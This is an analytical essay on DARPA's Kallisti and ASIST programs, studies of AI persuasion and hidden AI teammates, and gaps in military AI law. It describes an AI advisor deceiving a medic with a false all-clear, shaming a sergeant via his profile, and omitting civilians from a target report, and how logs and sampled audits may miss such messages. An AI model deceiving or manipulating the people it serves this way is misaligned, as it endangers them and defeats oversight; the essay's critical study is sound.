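The best argument for Kallisti is that a country can start a war because it misjudges how another will respond. In an invented example, a rival is thinking of seizing a disputed island. It values the island at 40 points and expects to lose 100 if the United States fights back. If p is the rival's estimate of the chance that this happens, it attacks when

40 − 100p > 0

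or in other words when p is below 40 percent. Suppose the real chance is 70 percent, but the rival believes it is 30. The rival will attack and probably regret it. If software could detect this mistake, the United States could make its intentions clearer, and it would only have to raise the rival's estimate above 40 percent to prevent the attack. This is much like telling a rescuer about a victim she has overlooked. Because the message is true and open, it would not count as manipulation under Carroll and colleagues' definition.

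The same calculation can favor a bluff. If the real chance that the United States will fight is only 10 percent, a message that raises the rival's estimate to 50 percent still prevents the attack. DARPA did not mention deception in the public notices. But the Arizona State planner needed a separate restriction to rule out white lies to teammates, and designers have less reason to add one for messages to adversaries.

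The rival's decision also depends on how much it wants the island, which nobody can look up. If the island is worth 80 points to the rival, it will attack even when it thinks a fight is 50 percent likely.

DARPA wanted the software to notice when an adversary's strategy changes. In the first two notices, it proposed splitting a strategy into "basis vectors", which are building blocks that add up to the whole when each has the right weight. DARPA did not publish a method, but a simple version might work as follows. Analysts describe two patterns in how the rival's ships behave near the island. On ordinary patrol they come within a mile of American ships in 10 percent of encounters, and when applying pressure they do so in 60 percent. If w is the weight on pressure, then

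share of close approaches = 0.6w + 0.1(1 − w)

A share of 20 percent means that w is 0.2. If the share rises to 35 percent, w has risen to 0.5.

The software has now detected a change but not explained it. The rival may have decided to take the island, or it may now fear that the United States is about to do so. A warning could prevent a war in the first case and help to start one in the second. So it makes sense that Kallisti tries to model beliefs separately from rewards, but the ships' movements alone fit both explanations.

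It would also be very hard to test whether the software's advice was good. Suppose rivals attack in 5 percent of such crises when nobody warns them. Peace will then follow a useless warning 95 percent of the time and a perfect warning 100 percent of the time, so one peaceful outcome is almost no evidence that the warning worked. International crises are rare and differ a lot from each other. A model could do well in simulation mainly because its designers also wrote the simulated adversary.

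### Teammates and adversaries compared

Like the ASIST agents that Elliott and Sandberg described, Kallisti's software would infer people's goals and beliefs, but it would use those inferences to influence an opponent rather than to help a team.

| | Teammates in ASIST | Adversaries in Kallisti |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Full game records, conversations and questionnaires | Sources not public; adversaries have reason to hide or fake evidence |
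| What the software infers | Beliefs, goals and needs, and in some agents emotions | Beliefs, risks and rewards, and strategies |
| Objective | Help the team do its task | Help US officials influence what the adversary does |
| Consent | Players volunteered for the study | None |
| Correction by the person modeled | Players could ignore advice, and their next actions updated the model | Adversaries cannot see the model and may mislead it on purpose |
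| Checking the inferences | Experimenters knew what each player had read | Leaders' real beliefs may never come out |

The general method for modeling teammates could also be used to model adversaries. DARPA's *ASIST* explains theory of mind in terms that would describe Kallisti equally well. Inverse planning and POMDPs do not require the person being modeled to be on the same side. An advisor's forecast of how a player will react to a message has the same structure as a forecast of how a rival will react to a threat.

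Kallisti could not reuse the numbers fitted to ASIST's players, because they describe how people play one game. It also could not assume that people mostly try to be understood. Suppose troops gather near a port four times as often when a country is planning an invasion as when it is not. Seeing them there raises a 50 percent estimate of an invasion to 80 percent. But if the country uses the same gathering as a feint, so that troops appear there just as often when no invasion is planned, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

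Adversaries also don't offer long acquaintance. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reports a talk in which Davis, the program manager, argued that human teams succeed because their members learn each other's intent, priorities and emotional reactions over time. "You can't pretrain relationships," he said. According to DARPA's page *Eric Davis*, he led research on human-machine teaming at the company Galois before joining DARPA in 2024. Davis has therefore worked on both human-machine teaming and modelling adversaries, but DARPA's public notices for Kallisti mention no code, data or staff from ASIST.

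Methods for modelling adversaries could also be used on teammates, which is the greater concern for soldiers. Software that searches for the incentive most likely to change a rival general's mind could do the same for a friendly general, probably with more success, because a military has far better data on its own people. CoVar (2026), a small AI company, announced a separate DARPA contract to study how decision-makers' characteristics influence their behavior. It wants to identify what builds trust and makes people more willing to delegate to AI. Like ASIST's player profiles, this information could help someone steer the people it describes.

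Both kinds of modeling may end up in one system. The call for proposals for DARPA's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* (2026) includes strategy generation and human-machine teaming among its three research areas. A system that models both the enemy and the commander would need strict limits on what it may use each model for.

### When an opponent's mind is worth modeling

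Modeling minds takes a lot of computation, and it may add nothing. Gurney, who worked on the University of Southern California's ASIST advisor, thinks ASIST's tasks hardly needed theory of mind and has proposed a causal model of when an AI system in a conflict should use it. In this model, the decision depends mainly on three quantities.

Information asymmetry, IA, is the degree to which the two sides know different things. It runs from 0 to 1, and Gurney regards it as a precondition, because if both sides know the same things there is nothing to infer. Accessible tractability, AT, also from 0 to 1, is how far the system can find its best move by analysis alone, for example with game theory. Relative sophistication, RS, is the system's own reasoning ability divided by its estimate of the opponent's. The system starts modeling the opponent's mind if

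λ₁ × IA + λ₂ × (1 − AT) + λ₃ × |RS − 1| > θ

The λs are weights and θ is the engagement threshold. Gurney leaves all of these numbers open, so the values below are assumptions.

Suppose the software advising the United States about the island has a sophistication of 0.9. It can't observe the rival's sophistication, so it averages its own level with the 0.6 inferred from the rival's behavior. The resulting estimate is 0.75, so RS is 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2.

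| Quantity | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetry | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Lack of an analytical solution (1 − AT) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Distance of RS from 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The total is 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the software starts to model what the rival believes. If officials only want to know whether the rival's ships can reach the island by morning, IA might be 0.1, AT 0.9 and RS 1. The total is then 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the software only does the arithmetic.

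The system accepts its conclusion about the opponent only if a score passes a second threshold. Stronger signals and higher sophistication raise the score, and complexity lowers it. For example, if signals are 0.6, sophistication is 0.9 and complexity is 0.7, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, the score is 0.30 + 0.27 − 0.21 = 0.36, which passes a threshold of 0.3. With signals of only 0.3, the score falls to 0.21, and the software discards the conclusion. In a crisis, this could stop officials from acting on very little evidence. However, if designers overrate their system's sophistication, it will accept conclusions too readily.

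A more serious problem is that Gurney treats an RS of 1 as a sign of accurate calibration, but the ratio doesn't include the opponent's actual ability. If the software wrongly assumes that the rival reasons exactly as it does, RS is 1 and adds nothing to the total, even though the software badly needs to reconsider its assumption. Gurney does warn that judging others by oneself could cause systematic errors across cultures. Software for predicting foreign leaders would be especially prone to these errors.

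The formula also doesn't fully enforce the precondition. With the weights above, if AT is 0 and RS is 2, the total is 0.6 even when IA is 0, so the system models a mind it has nothing to learn about. Gurney acknowledges that multiplying by IA would prevent this, but prefers to let future simulations and experiments decide. The model also covers only a single encounter between two agents, while deterrence depends heavily on what each side remembers from earlier ones.

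Gurney wants designers to optimize the model of an opponent's mind for accuracy and to keep it separate from the software that chooses actions. Inspectors could then examine each part on its own. But the separation also makes dual use easier, because someone could connect the same model to a system with any goal.

### Claims about domestic use, and who could check

Some commentators fear that the government will use such software against its own citizens. The Sociable asks whether police or companies might use it, and compares the program to Total Information Awareness, a DARPA project started after the September 11, 2001 attacks to identify terrorists by searching huge amounts of data. It also points out that a 2017 Pentagon dictionary defined an adversary as a potentially hostile "party" against which the use of force may be envisaged, without saying that the party must be a state. International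 Man claims that the program would build "avatars" of enemy decision-makers from sources such as intercepted signals and social media.

These are claims about what might happen or what DARPA has not disclosed. In its public notices, DARPA neither mentions nor rules out police use, commercial use, social media or avatars. The mathematics would work on any group whose behavior somebody can observe, so any protection for citizens has to come from law and control over the data.

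The software can also influence the officials who use it, because a ranked list of simulated options can shape a decision as much as an advisor's message does. DARPA has published no test of whether officials would trust such a list too much or too little. Showing how the ranking changes with the assumptions would be a useful safeguard. For example, if officials learned that the recommended warning fails when the island is worth 80 points to the rival instead of 40, they would have a good reason to ask where the 40 came from.

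Gurney leaves the ethics of dual use to future work, but argues that such analysis works best when it rests on evidence of how systems actually behave. Outside researchers can get such evidence for ASIST, because much of its data is public, but for Kallisti they would need results that DARPA has not released.

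## How speaking style and hidden identity change what people do: persuasion experiments

DARPA has paid for experiments on what makes people follow a machine's advice, though it has not shown that software can change a rival's mind. Arizona State University and Aptima, which also worked on ASIST, ran the experiments in a Minecraft rescue game. In *Human-system collaboration and communication methods in a synthetic test environment*, Champoux, Klinefelter and colleagues (2022) set out to identify the factors that increase "adherence to guidance", or compliance. They warned that both too much and too little compliance can be dangerous, but they measured only whether a player took the advised action in time, not whether the advice was good.

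### Commands and information

*Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions* (Amresh, Cooke and Fouse, 2023) describes two experiments. In the first, a researcher posing as an AI sent text messages to 18 teams of three players. Some messages were commands, such as to switch to the medic role or go to the library. Others only gave information, for example that rubble on the right side of the map still needed clearing. Two coders reviewed the recordings and noted whether players tried to follow, disregarded or discussed each message.

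Players followed the informative messages significantly more often than the commands (χ² = 17.2, N = 138, p < 0.01). Amresh and colleagues do not report the percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear. They suggest that players may not have trusted the advisor enough to obey it, but accepted that it knew the state of the map. Many players were also very experienced with Minecraft and may have preferred their own judgment.

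The informative messages may seem more effective only because they suggest things players would do anyway. Exploring is most of the game, so players will almost always appear to follow a message saying that more of the map needs exploring. Suppose that, without any messages, players would do what the informative messages suggest 60 percent of the time and what the commands demand 20 percent of the time. The informative messages would then look three times as effective even if nobody read either kind. Amresh and colleagues do not report how often players took the same actions unprompted, so this explanation cannot be ruled out.

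If the difference is real, it makes improper influence harder to notice. A player can object to a command because it tells her what she is supposed to do, but if she draws the conclusion herself from information, she may think the decision was entirely her own. An advisor could try to keep a medic out of the east wing by reporting every victim in the west wing, and an inspector who searched the log for bad instructions would find none.

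In the second experiment, a program with fixed rules replaced the researcher. If a medic had saved nobody for 30 seconds, for example, the program named a room with a victim in it. Four teams of three played repeatedly over several weeks. For half of that time the program sent advice whenever a rule applied ("push"), and for the other half it sent advice only when a player asked ("pull"). Amresh and colleagues report 24 games per team, but Champoux and colleagues had earlier reported 36. The published statistics imply about 149 games in total, which is closer to 36 per team.

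The program sent an average of 26.4 messages per game under push and 6.8 under pull. Players followed a similar share of the messages in both conditions, so they followed roughly four times as much advice under push. Yet they did not save significantly more victims. Champoux and colleagues mention that scores may have been close to the maximum, and Amresh and colleagues noticed that bored teams stuck to strategies they considered good enough.

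These experiments cannot show whether people obey a human more readily than a program, because Amresh and colleagues never compared the two advisors directly and players saw both as AI.

### Teammates that nobody recognized as machines

The other experiments in this section are civilian and have no known defense funding. They are included because the military studies seldom measured how much an agent changed people's opinions, or what happened when people did not know it was an agent.

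Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyzed data from 905 people recruited online. Each person did a task alone, discussed it for ten minutes in a three-member text chat, and then did it again alone. Depending on the group, the task was to rank items for surviving a crash in freezing weather, decide whom a self-driving car should protect, or invent a movie plot. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents without the participants' knowledge. The agents had neutral names like everyone else, wrote casually with occasional mistakes, and were told never to reveal that they were AI. Supportive agents encouraged people and looked for agreement, while contrarian agents questioned and disagreed.

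Afterward, participants labeled 30.8 percent of their AI teammates and 27.6 percent of their human teammates as AI, so they could barely tell the two apart.

The agents still changed the groups. Yan and colleagues measured psychological safety, the feeling that one can take risks, admit mistakes and raise problems in a team without suffering for it. Raters who did not know which groups contained AI also scored the quality of each discussion. The table gives differences from all-human groups in standard deviations, and "no clear change" marks differences that were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

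| Hidden AI teammates | Psychological safety | Quality of discussion | Individual improvement on the survival task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supportive | No clear change | +0.59 | No clear change |
| Two supportive | No clear change | No clear change | +0.62 |
| One contrarian | −0.67 | −0.86 | +0.85 |
| Two contrarian | −0.88 | No clear change | No clear change |

The agents did not clearly change individual performance on the other two tasks. The figures for safety and discussion quality also seem to come from only one of the three tasks, judging by the number of groups the statistics imply, so these effects may be less general than Yan and colleagues suggest.

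One contrarian agent made people feel less safe, yet their survival rankings moved closer to the experts', perhaps because being contradicted made them reconsider. Feeling less safe could harm a military team more than a group of strangers who spend ten minutes together, because a medic who hesitates to raise problems is less likely to challenge a bad message. An agent could therefore weaken one of the main checks on its influence just by being unpleasant, without saying anything false.

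The result for supportive agents seems at odds with the third ASIST study, where encouragement was associated with lower scores. This is probably because the supportive agents replied to what people had written, while some ASIST advisors repeated stock phrases.

Yan and colleagues found that the effects of the agents' style remained after accounting for how well each person detected AI. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of secrecy, because no group knew it had an AI member. It also included no people instructed to be contrarian, so a disagreeable person might have had the same effect.

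### One conversation against eight weeks

The strongest evidence that AI can change opinions comes from work funded by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

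The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

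This advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

A detailed model of the listener may therefore matter less than one might expect from the ASIST player profiles. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes one study in which tailoring messages to people's psychological profiles made the messages significantly more persuasive, and another in which it added little.

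Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much people thought the persuader had made things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans, and the models could persuade people in either direction. People reported more trust in AI after a model had argued for the conspiracy than after it had argued against it, which is the opposite of well-calibrated trust. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

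A field experiment seems to point the other way. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The gap was smaller but still large on the full attitude scale (0.034 versus 0.36 standard deviations).

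The covert chatbot could discuss the policy only when a user brought it up, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that secrecy itself weakens influence. If only one user in ten mentioned the policy, and the chatbot moved each of those users by 10 points, the average effect across all users would be 1 point. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect may have had less time to fade.

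The effects faded over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

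*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides better evidence on openness. Public bodies in Taiwan and Bavaria supported the research. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot, and only what they learned about it beforehand varied. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without any notice and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying it as AI. When people also saw its instructions, including one to conceal its aim to persuade, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

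The label probably failed because 98 to 99 percent of every group recognized the chatbot as AI anyway. Participants who learned from the instructions what the chatbot was trying to do argued back more. Openness about intent therefore reduces influence, and the open conversation that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested probably worked despite its openness. Similarly, when DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned some of their 2,144 American participants that a chatbot was biased against their party, it became 28 percent less persuasive.

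### Being liked and being obeyed

A manner that makes people like an agent more can also make them less likely to follow it. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni but does not give the number of participants. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less often they changed their answer to match. In the second, people again preferred a humanlike voice but listened more to a robotic one when judging moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges.

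In the third experiment, people played a game in which each side could cooperate or not. They cooperated less and less with a humanlike agent, while their cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady. In the fourth, which used a driving simulator, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. This is a serious limitation, because driving was the most realistic of the four tasks and the closest to a military one.

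Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, offers another reason why seeming like a machine might help. In these studies, participants talked to a language model about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in disputing it. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which people's beliefs about their partner made little difference, so the effect may depend on the subject.

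If these results hold for military teams, disguising an advisor as a friendly comrade could make it less influential. A plain machine voice that reports facts might be the most effective style, and it would also arouse the least suspicion. Nobody has tested such a voice with the wording that Amresh and colleagues used.

Favorable ratings of an advisor poorly predict what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that people considered AI advisors more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donated the same amount whether they talked to an AI, a human or nobody. Hackenburg and colleagues found a large effect on donations, but their AI had instructions to raise money and used a strategy chosen for that purpose. They also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were uncorrelated.

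### From paid volunteers to a unit under orders

None of these experiments tested serving troops, and the differences do not all point in the same direction.

Long arguments probably matter less during a mission. The policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the AI lost its advantage over the best human persuaders when it wrote short messages slowly. An advisor can't make many claims to a medic who reads one line between two rooms. A staff officer who spends an evening planning an operation with a chatbot is in a situation much more like that of Hackenburg's participants.

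But experiments on political opinions may understate how easily a trusted advisor could mislead people about facts on a mission. Voters usually have some opinion about a policy and can think it over for weeks, whereas a rescuer has no settled opinion about whether a particular room holds a victim and may have no way to find out except by opening the door. The advisor seldom needs to win an argument with her, because she only has to believe one sentence, such as "the room is empty."

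Fading is also less of an obstacle to manipulation when people act on a belief right away. A false belief that lasts two minutes can send a medic to the wrong wing, while an effect that shrinks from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months may have little influence on a distant election.

Civilians can also ignore a chatbot. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, and Hackenburg and colleagues list limited attention among the factors that could reduce them. Soldiers may be ordered to use an AI advisor. Almost everything it tells them will concern the mission, so, unlike the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment, it would not have to wait for its subject to come up.

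Military discipline could either strengthen or weaken an advisor's influence. The players who preferred information to commands were volunteers, mostly experienced gamers, who lost nothing by ignoring the advisor. Soldiers who assume their commander backs the machine might obey its commands more readily than its hints. They may also have learned to confirm important reports with a second source, which would protect them from a single false message if they have time to check. Time pressure also leaves less opportunity to argue back, which people did more when they knew a chatbot's purpose.

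A unit would know that its advisor is an AI meant to change what its members do. But the people protected in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had seen the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. Soldiers told only that the advisor is there to help the team have just its owner's description, which may be false. Even an honest notice could lose its effect as soldiers get used to seeing it every day.

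## Rules that apply when a military AI influences its own users

None of the main public rules on military AI clearly forbids an advisor from manipulating the unit it serves. In a hypothetical case, an army gives an infantry platoon an advisor like those in ASIST, but running on a language model. The platoon is searching damaged buildings. The advisor has access to the radio traffic, the drone video and a profile of each soldier. It communicates by text and controls no weapons. One afternoon it sends these three messages.

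| Message | What the advisor writes | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| False all-clear | It tells the medic that the east wing is empty, so that she hurries to the wounded in the west wing | Nobody has searched the east wing |
| Shaming message | It tells a tired sergeant that his squad is losing patience with him | This is true, but the advisor chose it because his profile indicates that he obeys when ashamed |
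| One-sided target report | It tells the lieutenant that armed men have entered a building, and he calls in a strike | It leaves out the family that a drone filmed there an hour earlier |

### Protections for research subjects

The players in ASIST had legal protection. Pynadath and colleagues report that the review boards of all the participating institutions and the US Army's human-research office approved the third study. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, such boards weigh the risks and usually require informed consent. A Pentagon instruction also bars superiors from influencing a soldier's decision whether to join a study.

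Most of this protection probably ends when the advisor is used outside the laboratory. The Common Rule covers systematic investigations designed to produce generalizable knowledge, and it excludes authorized operational activities in support of defense missions. A commander can order the platoon to use a fielded advisor without asking anyone's consent. The supplier might send two versions of a message to different platoons to see which soldiers obey more often. It could argue that this was not research if it only wanted to improve its product.

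Even within a study, the regulation mainly governs risk and consent. A board could approve the false all-clear in a Minecraft game because nobody can get hurt. It would normally expect the experimenters to explain the false message to the players afterward, whereas the medic in the platoon has no right to such an explanation.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can act by themselves. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The 2023 version also set up a working group to help senior officials review such weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

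The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone has switched it on. The false all-clear and the shaming message involve no weapon, so the directive does not cover them. The one-sided report did lead to a strike, but the lieutenant picked the target, and under the directive that choice was his.

Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive lists faulty human-machine interaction among the possible causes of failure. This may not cover the report, because a failure in this sense means that a system does not work as intended. An advisor built to get quick decisions may have worked as intended when it left out the family.

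*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply the directive to drones and munitions and overlook the software that directs them. It proposes two formulations. The first covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would still exclude the advisor because the lieutenant intervened. The second covers any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include the one-sided report. Even then, the directive would need a new requirement about what the software tells people, since the lieutenant did exercise judgment.

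There has been an opportunity to add one. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and no revised text appears to be public. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued in July that the directive needed tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse different classes of weapon, but did not need an overhaul. Tighter definitions of weapons would not help the platoon, because its advisor is not a weapon.

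Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The text calls for appropriate human judgment, which can mean a decision to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. The official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. For the platoon, this means the lieutenant is responsible for the strike even though the advisor withheld the fact that would have stopped it.

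### The Pentagon's AI principles and their successors

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" is the most useful to the platoon, because it calls for methods that people can audit. "Governable" calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. An inspector could cite both when asking to see the advisor's records, but neither principle limits what the advisor may do to change a soldier's mind.

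The 2023 directive made the principles part of the rules for weapons programs. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz stressed that the directive did not cover science and technology work. The directive therefore did not apply to experiments like ASIST, and it doesn't apply to an unarmed advisor.

Policy has since put more weight on speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum to accelerate the use of AI. It rejects models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and it orders benchmarks for objectivity. This is the closest current Pentagon policy comes to a truthfulness rule. However, a benchmark that tests answers to questions would probably miss all three messages, because nobody in the platoon had asked the advisor anything.

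NSPM-11 replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. It does not mention the five principles. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives", so an advisor that its owner can set to shame sergeants counts as steerable.

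The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify a system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. This would cover an enemy or supplier who secretly changed the advisor's goals, but not a change the government approved. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it, which gives inspectors a reason to ask for logs. It forbids embedding ideological bias and conducting unlawful surveillance, but has no clause on how AI may influence its users.

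Critics have concentrated on other gaps. EPIC, a privacy organization, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, a governance policy for national security systems and standard testing methods. A rule about influencing users could be in one of these without outsiders knowing.

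### The European ban that exempts armies

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to forbidding what the advisor does. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that distorts people's behavior through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect, so a regulator would not have to prove that anyone intended harm.

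If a fire brigade used the same advisor, the false all-clear would probably break this rule, since a person in the east wing could die. A report that left out a gas leak to get a crew into a building quickly might break it too. The shaming message is a harder case because it may only upset the sergeant for an afternoon. The Act separately bans most AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, with an exception for safety that a fire brigade could try to use.

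The platoon gets none of this protection, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not on the type of product. A company that sold the same AI advisor to armies and fire brigades would have to make the civilian version comply, and an army that bought that version unchanged might benefit indirectly.

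### Agreements on human control

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said afterward that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

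Even a binding version would allow all three messages, because a human acted on each one. Most wording elsewhere would allow them too. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several formulas. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO asks for appropriate judgment and clear human responsibility, and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

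These rules all require a human to decide, but none of them governs how the machine influences the decision. Suppose that lieutenants who know everything the drones have seen would order strikes in 20 of 100 such cases, while lieutenants who get the one-sided report would order strikes in 70 of them. Humans make all 100 decisions either way, so the rules are satisfied even though the report has changed at least 50 of the decisions.

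A lawyer could argue that control is not "meaningful", or judgment "appropriate", when the person lacks an essential fact that the machine has. This reading is sensible, and governments could adopt it without negotiating new wording. But so far it is only a possible interpretation, and the American directive would first have to apply to software that isn't a weapon.

The law is clearer about human advisors. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a staff officer commits a crime by knowingly giving a commander a false official statement with intent to deceive. The code applies to people, so it might apply to someone who deliberately set the AI advisor to lie. It would not apply to anyone if the AI advisor had learned to send false all-clear messages because they made rescues faster.

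### The drive to make airmen trust AI

While these rules were under revision, the US Air Force was trying to get its people to trust AI more. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall says simulations and exercises will be key to building operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), which are semiautonomous and uncrewed.

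Comfort is as poor a target as reported trust, which ASIST aimed for. Designers of the simulations could test whether operators' trust is warranted by making the aircraft fail in some missions and recording whether operators notice, as the scout robot experiments did. An exercise in which the aircraft always performs well would raise trust whether or not it was warranted.

Weapons makers have their own reasons to want operators to trust their systems. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, quotes Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes anti-drone weapons. Hiatt argues that airmen must trust their system when a swarm of drones leaves them only seconds to react. He wants humans in the loop at first and eventually outside it. He is right that an operator who hesitates may lose the base, but he gave no figures for how often the weapon works or how often an operator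 would be right to override it, so readers cannot judge how much trust it deserves.

Major General Luke Cropsey comes closer to discussing trust calibration in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He favors starting with narrow uses of AI, where operators know roughly what the results should look like and can check them. This works well for a route or a fuel estimate, but less well for the lieutenant, who would expect a report of armed men in a war zone.

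In the same month as Hiatt's remarks, witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 warned about speed, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). For example, if software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs four minutes to check each one, she can check only 15. She has to reject the other 45, leave them waiting or approve them unchecked.

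The speed of an approval matters, but it doesn't show whether trust is warranted either. An officer can make the right or wrong decision about a target in ten seconds or in an hour. Slowing down would have saved the family in the building only if the lieutenant had used the time to look at the drone video himself.

### Which safeguards would catch the three messages

Several safeguards could fill part of the gap without waiting for a treaty or a new directive.

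| Safeguard | False all-clear | Shaming message | One-sided target report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of messages and the data behind them | Yes, if someone compares the two | Only if the log includes the profile | Yes, if someone looks for what is missing |
| Truthfulness constraint | Yes | No | No |
| Tests with deliberately wrong advice | Show whether the medic would check | No | Show whether the lieutenant would ask for more |
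| Disclosure of user profiles | No | Partly | No |
| Independent evaluation | Yes, if it tests similar situations | Yes, by changing the profile | Yes, by checking for omissions |

Logs make most of the other safeguards possible. DARPA has started a research program with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The program's guide, *AI Forge*, asks for tools that keep verifiable records of a system's interactions so that people can analyze errors and assign responsibility. The advisor's log would have to include the drone video of the family as well as its messages, because the report contained no false sentence.

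Someone also has to read the log. If the advisor sends 200 messages a day and three are improper, an inspector who reads ten at random has only a 14 percent chance of seeing any of the three. It would be better to read every message that declares a place safe or describes a target. DARPA's guide suggests something similar for AI agents, where only high-stakes actions need immediate approval and the rest are audited statistically or monitored later. Checking only a sample of the rest could miss the shaming message, which is acceptable if the harm is small but less so if the advisor sends such messages every day.

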